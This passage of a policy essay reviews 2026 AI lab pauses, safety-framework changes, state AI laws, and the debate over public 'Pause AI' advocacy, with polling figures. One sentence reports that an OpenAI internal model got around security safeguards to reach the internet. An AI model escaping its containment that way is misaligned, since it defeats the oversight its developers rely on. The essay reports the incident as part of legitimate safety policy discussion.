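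Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn far more scrutiny than admitting to high risk in a report. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment that the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new requirement to publish a risk report every three to six months, though Anthropic will still mostly be assessing itself.

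Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarifies that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, as it could before it had a policy.

### What delayed training in 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training later in the year. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while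 smaller runs produced more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

OpenAI named the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the two main causes of the pause. So a preset capability threshold played a part but didn't trigger the pause by itself. OpenAI spent the two weeks securing its research systems and extending its monitoring, which looks more like a response to the break-in. According to the Inquirer, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had always said it would act if it "felt" that abilities were outstripping safety, a standard that leaves the decision to the company's judgement.

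In other ways the episode resembled what the author wanted. OpenAI gave safety research priority on its newly secured systems and required evidence before the largest run could proceed. It also announced that Astra might have crossed the threshold before OpenAI was sure, despite the added burden. The extra monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But crossing the threshold didn't delay Astra for long. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the crossing and was describing the stronger safeguards it would use to release the model.

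*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. It isn't clear whether this was a separate delay. If it was, an incident again prompted it.

Anthropic delayed its next model without a rule requiring it to. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November until at least January. His main reasons, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called the decision proactive. Neither reason is a capability threshold, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. Companies will evidently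 sometimes slow down without a rule, but they choose when and for how long.

### From promises to law

The author asked for regulation, so the end of one company's voluntary promise doesn't refute the proposal. If anything, it shows why the author wanted a law. A company can't rewrite a law two weeks after an awkward test result, and companies covered by the same law have much less reason to worry about losing ground to each other. By early 2025, one person discussing Hubinger's argument had concluded that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, but that the same policies might be if international regulation enforced them.

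A law wouldn't make the biology tests less ambiguous, though. The developer would also have more to lose by declaring a threshold crossed, since there would be no escape clause. Somebody else would therefore need to run the tests or at least see the results.

Amodei has moved some way towards this. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower improvement so that safety work could keep up, and Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legally requiring such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. People working inside a company would be much harder to fool than people who receive its reports. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through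 carelessness, even if they have complied with the law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That would give them a reason to care about dangers the tests miss.

The speed limit differs from a conditional pause. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait ends on schedule regardless of the test results, whereas the author's pause would end only when the developer had shown that the risk was under control.

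The 14-day wait is also very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that getting from the start of runaway self-improvement to extremely capable AI would take six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, and probably less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law itself. Over six generations, that would come to 12 to 18 months.

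Amodei still rejects a pause, but he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. This is a kind of conditional pause in which the company judges whether the condition is met. The author wanted regulators to set the condition in advance.

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, is closer to the post. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they hope the labs will agree to this together. The threshold requirement is nearly the author's rule, and it has the same gap, since much depends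 on who decides what is sufficient.

In a short commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He also notes that OpenAI cites perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. Perplexity indicates a model's general power but doesn't directly show whether the model can copy itself or break into a computer. A threshold based on perplexity would be closer to "more powerful than GPT-4" than to the tests AnonResearcherMajorAILab had in mind.

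## Whether public pressure for a pause helps

The author divides the work of persuading governments to pass a conditional pause into advocacy to AI labs and researchers, to policymakers, and to the public. The author supports the first two, and thought in 2023 that both were already working. Lab leaders had signed a public statement about extinction risk, Britain had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and a California senator had introduced SB 294, a bill about "responsible scaling".

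The author opposes advocacy only when it is directed at the public and aims to create pressure for a pause. This objection doesn't cover campaigns to recruit alignment researchers or lobbying of officials by small, vocal groups. The author counts such lobbying as advocacy to policymakers, which the author broadly supports.

### One gain and five harms

Most public campaigns fail because it is very hard to reach enough people to create pressure, so the author considers the ones that succeed. These would have the "huge" advantage of giving governments, labs and researchers more will to act, and more would get done.

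The author weighs five harms against this. Campaigns lose nuance, and the public would probably ask for an unconditional pause because a conditional one takes too long to explain. Labs would put their effort into safety work that looks good, and governments would do the same with policy. The author gives examples from environmentalism, including bans on plastic straws and opposition to nuclear power, but admits to not having checked them. For AI, the author imagines the public turning against RLHF, a method that trains models using people's ratings of their answers. Politicians might regulate it so heavily that labs would switch to having AI improve itself, which the author expects would be much less safe.

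The other two harms are controversy and deadlock. The author thinks it is very hard to reach much of the public without becoming controversial, and that governments sometimes act on an issue only while few voters are paying attention.

The author found the history of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology "quite worrying" as a guide to what controversy might do to alignment. A commenter replied that neither field ever had backers like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award-winning computer scientists who were already warning about AI. Their support is a good reason to doubt that scientists will shun alignment, but it is less reassuring about politics. Leading scientists have warned about climate change for decades, and the issue still divides voters.

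### What the argument depends on

The author says the pressure on labs is enough by itself to decide the matter, though he or she is uncertain how large the other harms are. The best alignment research is technical and hard to explain, so it wouldn't impress the public. Companies also want to protect their trade secrets, which would push them towards safety work they can discuss openly. At worst, they could replace their safety teams with compliance and public relations staff.

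One commenter doubted that this pressure mattered much, saying that good safety researchers have learned to resist bad incentives. The author replied that the problem was the company around them, which might fund safety work according to how well the public would receive the announcements, relabel popular projects as safety, or reject safety measures the public wouldn't like. Researchers might also hide their opinions from colleagues in case a well-meaning whistleblower leaked them. The author was already glad that effective altruists had little power over the labs' safety teams. Those teams could at least answer effective altruists by spending hundreds of hours on detailed posts, but the public wouldn't read such posts.

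All this would do the most damage if the best alignment work happens inside the labs. The author believes it does, because labs have the strongest models, the computing power, the engineers and the best researchers. The author calls this view controversial but guesses that most alignment researchers share it. Another commenter weakly disagreed on both points, saying that the most talented researchers they knew worked outside the labs and that many were reluctant to join one, though this might just reflect whom they knew. The author accepted that changing their mind on this would mean rethinking their position on public advocacy. They would probably still oppose it because of the other harms, but would be less sure.

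The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for a conditional pause, where the author trusts the leading companies not to game the rule in the short term. In this argument, the author expects the same companies to neglect real safety work to please the public. Both could be true if public demands are vaguer and harder to satisfy than a rule. But a rule that can stop a company's main project also gives it a strong reason to look safe.

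### Elmore's case for going to the public

Holly Elmore thought the AI safety movement was using only half of its available tactics. When most people still dismissed AI risk as science fiction, the movement could only work inside the system, through technical research, jobs at labs and quiet roles in government. After ChatGPT, the public was ready to listen. She pointed to the movements against slavery, for women's suffrage and against drunk driving as cases where outside pressure had helped to change the law, though she granted that cause is hard to prove.

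She expected outside pressure to help insiders too. Labs had little reason to make voluntary commitments, or to let ARC (the research centre behind ARC Evals) test their models, unless refusing would hurt them. With enough pressure, companies might beg ARC to evaluate them. She compared this to animal welfare, where the Humane League campaigns for reforms from meat companies while more radical activists break into farms at night. The threat of worse publicity makes the companies more willing to settle.

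Elmore chose "Pause AI" as the message because it was short and, she thought, hard to misinterpret in a harmful way. Legislators could work out the details. She also rejected waiting for the best moment to pause, because nobody knows how far development can safely go before superintelligence, a pause that begins close to that point leaves little room for error, and winning public support takes an unknown amount of time.

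The author agreed that public advocacy can get things done, and that a campaign would need some kind of pause as its message because anything else is too complicated. They also agreed that a "good cop / bad cop" strategy, in which one group makes blunt demands and another uses the pressure to negotiate something better, had worked for other causes. But they expected it to work only when the right policy is fairly clear, and they didn't think it was for alignment. A good cop also normally works for a separate organisation, as the Humane League is separate from meat companies. Many people working on existential risk from AI are employees of the labs, and public pressure would affect their work directly.

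That is a good objection to using the labs' own safety teams as the good cop, but a weaker one to Elmore's example, because ARC was a separate organisation. A conditional pause depends on tests that companies can't easily influence, so public pressure that got outside testers into the labs would help the author's own proposal.

AnonResearcherMajorAILab strongly disagreed that "Pause AI" was hard to misinterpret. They found the existing campaigns demoralising, while Elmore expected campaigning to raise morale. The author was encouraged by a protest against Meta, because earlier protests had targeted the labs that cared most about safety. The author also welcomed Elmore's willingness to take compute overhang seriously.

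Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended conditional commitments that autumn, viewed the campaigners more favorably. He thought they lacked a coherent policy but were building useful public support for regulation. This suggests another way to combine the two approaches, in which campaigners build public support and people like the author propose the policy.

### Desperate measures

One commenter liked the author's arguments but was pessimistic enough about AI to try "more desperate measures". The author replied that few people are pessimistic enough for this to make sense. If public advocacy makes things worse on average, the author thought that trying it would be crazy when the chance of doom is below 50%, and probably unreasonable until the chance reaches about 90%. The author also considered it uncooperative to damage other people's alignment work because you expect it to fail.

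Advocating for a pause could still be worth the risk if humanity's prospects are otherwise poor. Suppose humanity survives only if its safety efforts are good enough. Advocacy might lower the average quality of those efforts but make the result less predictable, for example by creating a small chance of a complete ban. If the usual efforts would almost certainly fall short, the added unpredictability can raise the chance of survival despite the lower average.

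The author suggested testing this with a mathematical model, and a simple one supports them. Suppose the quality of humanity's efforts follows a bell curve, and advocacy lowers the average by half a standard deviation while making the curve one and a half times as wide. Advocacy then improves the chance of survival only if the chance of doom was already above 84%. The commenter put the chance of doom at 89%, or 77% after allowing for other people's opinions. Under these assumptions, advocacy would cut the chance of survival from 23% to about 20% at the lower estimate and raise it from 11% to about 12.5% at the higher one. If advocacy lowered the average by less, it would help at lower levels of risk, but never below 50%.

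The commenter thought the optimists were the ones relying on luck, because they expected the institutions around AI to turn out saner than usual. The author answered that the commenter was relying on a saner public instead, and expressed deep distrust of politics and the public. The commenter hoped for luck but didn't expect it, and thought a crude demand to stop the research could be a good first step.

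The commenter then asked how the gamble would look to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. In the commenter's example, people face a 55% risk of death from AI over the next five years and an 82% risk over roughly ten. A pause won by public pressure removes the risk for the first five years but raises the total risk to 89%.

The author calculated the tradeoff in years of life, assuming that the average person has 40 left. Delaying a 55% chance of death by five years gains 0.55 × 5 = 2.75 years. Adding seven percentage points of risk later, when people have about 30 years left, loses 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 years. The pause therefore yields a net gain of about 0.65 years per person, though the author noted that the result is sensitive to the numbers.

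The author objected that this assumes the pause happens and works. A campaign might grow large enough to do harm but still not win a pause, and the author thought this might be more likely than success. Neither of them calculated how much this changes the result, but the break-even point follows from their numbers. If the harm comes whether or not there is a pause, the campaign's chance of winning one must be at least 2.1 ÷ 2.75, or about 76%. At even odds, the average person would lose about 0.7 years of life. If a failed campaign did only half the harm, the break-even chance would fall to about 62%, which is still high for a political campaign. Anyone who also cares about future generations would need better odds, because the extra seven points of risk would threaten those generations too.

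### Public opinion since 2023

In her 2023 post, Elmore cited polls, taken after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, in which 51% to 61% of Americans supported a pause. AnonResearcherMajorAILab trusted polls less, pointing out that about 32% of Americans say animals should have the same rights as people, but far fewer are vegetarian.

Support for slowing down is still high. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, just under two-thirds of Americans backed an immediate pause until safety is proven. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, after the Hugging Face break-in, 64% said too quickly and 8% too slowly in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The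 polls aren't strictly comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure", but they give no sign that the break-in alarmed the public as much as it did people in the industry.

Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart in their views on AI. In February, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) found that they held largely the same views of AI's progress and promise. Around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC the same. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, though the change of pollster could explain some of the increase.

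If the change is real, the most likely cause is Donald Trump's opposition to slowing AI down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he had come out against it by September because he worried that China would gain an advantage. The author had instead predicted that existential risk from AI would become controversial mainly because campaigners made strong, poorly supported claims, and that this needn't happen if they stopped. Trump's opposition fits Elmore's view that AI would become political whether or not safety campaigners got involved. Her nightmare was that Trump would endorse a pause and turn his opponents against it. He opposed slowing AI down instead, and most Republicans still think it is moving too fast.

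The polls give more support to the author's worry about nuance. About eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but about as many say the same about protecting workers. Data centres have also become an issue in major election races. Voters have many reasons to want AI slowed down, and a law that protected truck drivers' jobs wouldn't necessarily make a model safer.

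Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man linked to a violent attack had posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, the campaign group whose US branch Elmore founded. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One person's crime is weak evidence of whether peaceful campaigns work, but their opponents can easily use it to discredit them.

The author's most important prediction, about labs, is also the hardest to test because outsiders can't easily see which projects a company turned down or which opinions its researchers kept to themselves. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave public pressure as a main reason for holding back training in 2026, although companies may not admit to it. OpenAI's pause dealt with a real security failure, so at least some useful safety work continued while most of the public was uneasy about AI. But unease in polls is much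 weaker than the organised pressure the author feared.

### What became of SB 294

The author cited SB 294 as a sign that targeted advocacy to policymakers was working. Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the bill would have required companies to test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond. A reviewing body would have checked the plans and carried out audits where needed. SB 294 was an intent bill, which starts a discussion and can't become law without a full text. The author thought that "responsible scaling" would include a conditional pause, but the announcement describes no requirement to stop. Paul Christiano, founder of ARC, which had advised on the bill, said such policies could remove most of the risk "without meaningfully slowing down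 innovation".

Wiener's next bill, SB 1047, came closer to the author's idea. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the version he introduced in February 2024 would have required a developer to determine whether it could reasonably believe that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. This test included the margin the author wanted but left the judgement to the developer. The state senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. Wiener amended it heavily in August on the industry's advice, removing a planned state oversight division, according to the bill's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it.

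Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). But the law largely lets companies decide what they commit to. It also has no systematic way to check that they comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains.

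SB 53 doesn't require a pause. It could hold a company to a pause the company wrote into its own framework, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. About five months after Newsom signed the law, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though it gave other reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a conditional pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, and the companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

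The author told the pessimistic commenter that ambitious measures seemed "very doable" within about five years without a public campaign. Targeted advocacy helped produce SB 53 in two years, but the law is weaker than the outline the author had praised, which included audits. The commenter's doubt that governments would take ambitious measures without public pressure looks reasonable so far. But most Americans have wanted AI to slow down throughout this period, and that hasn't produced a pause either.
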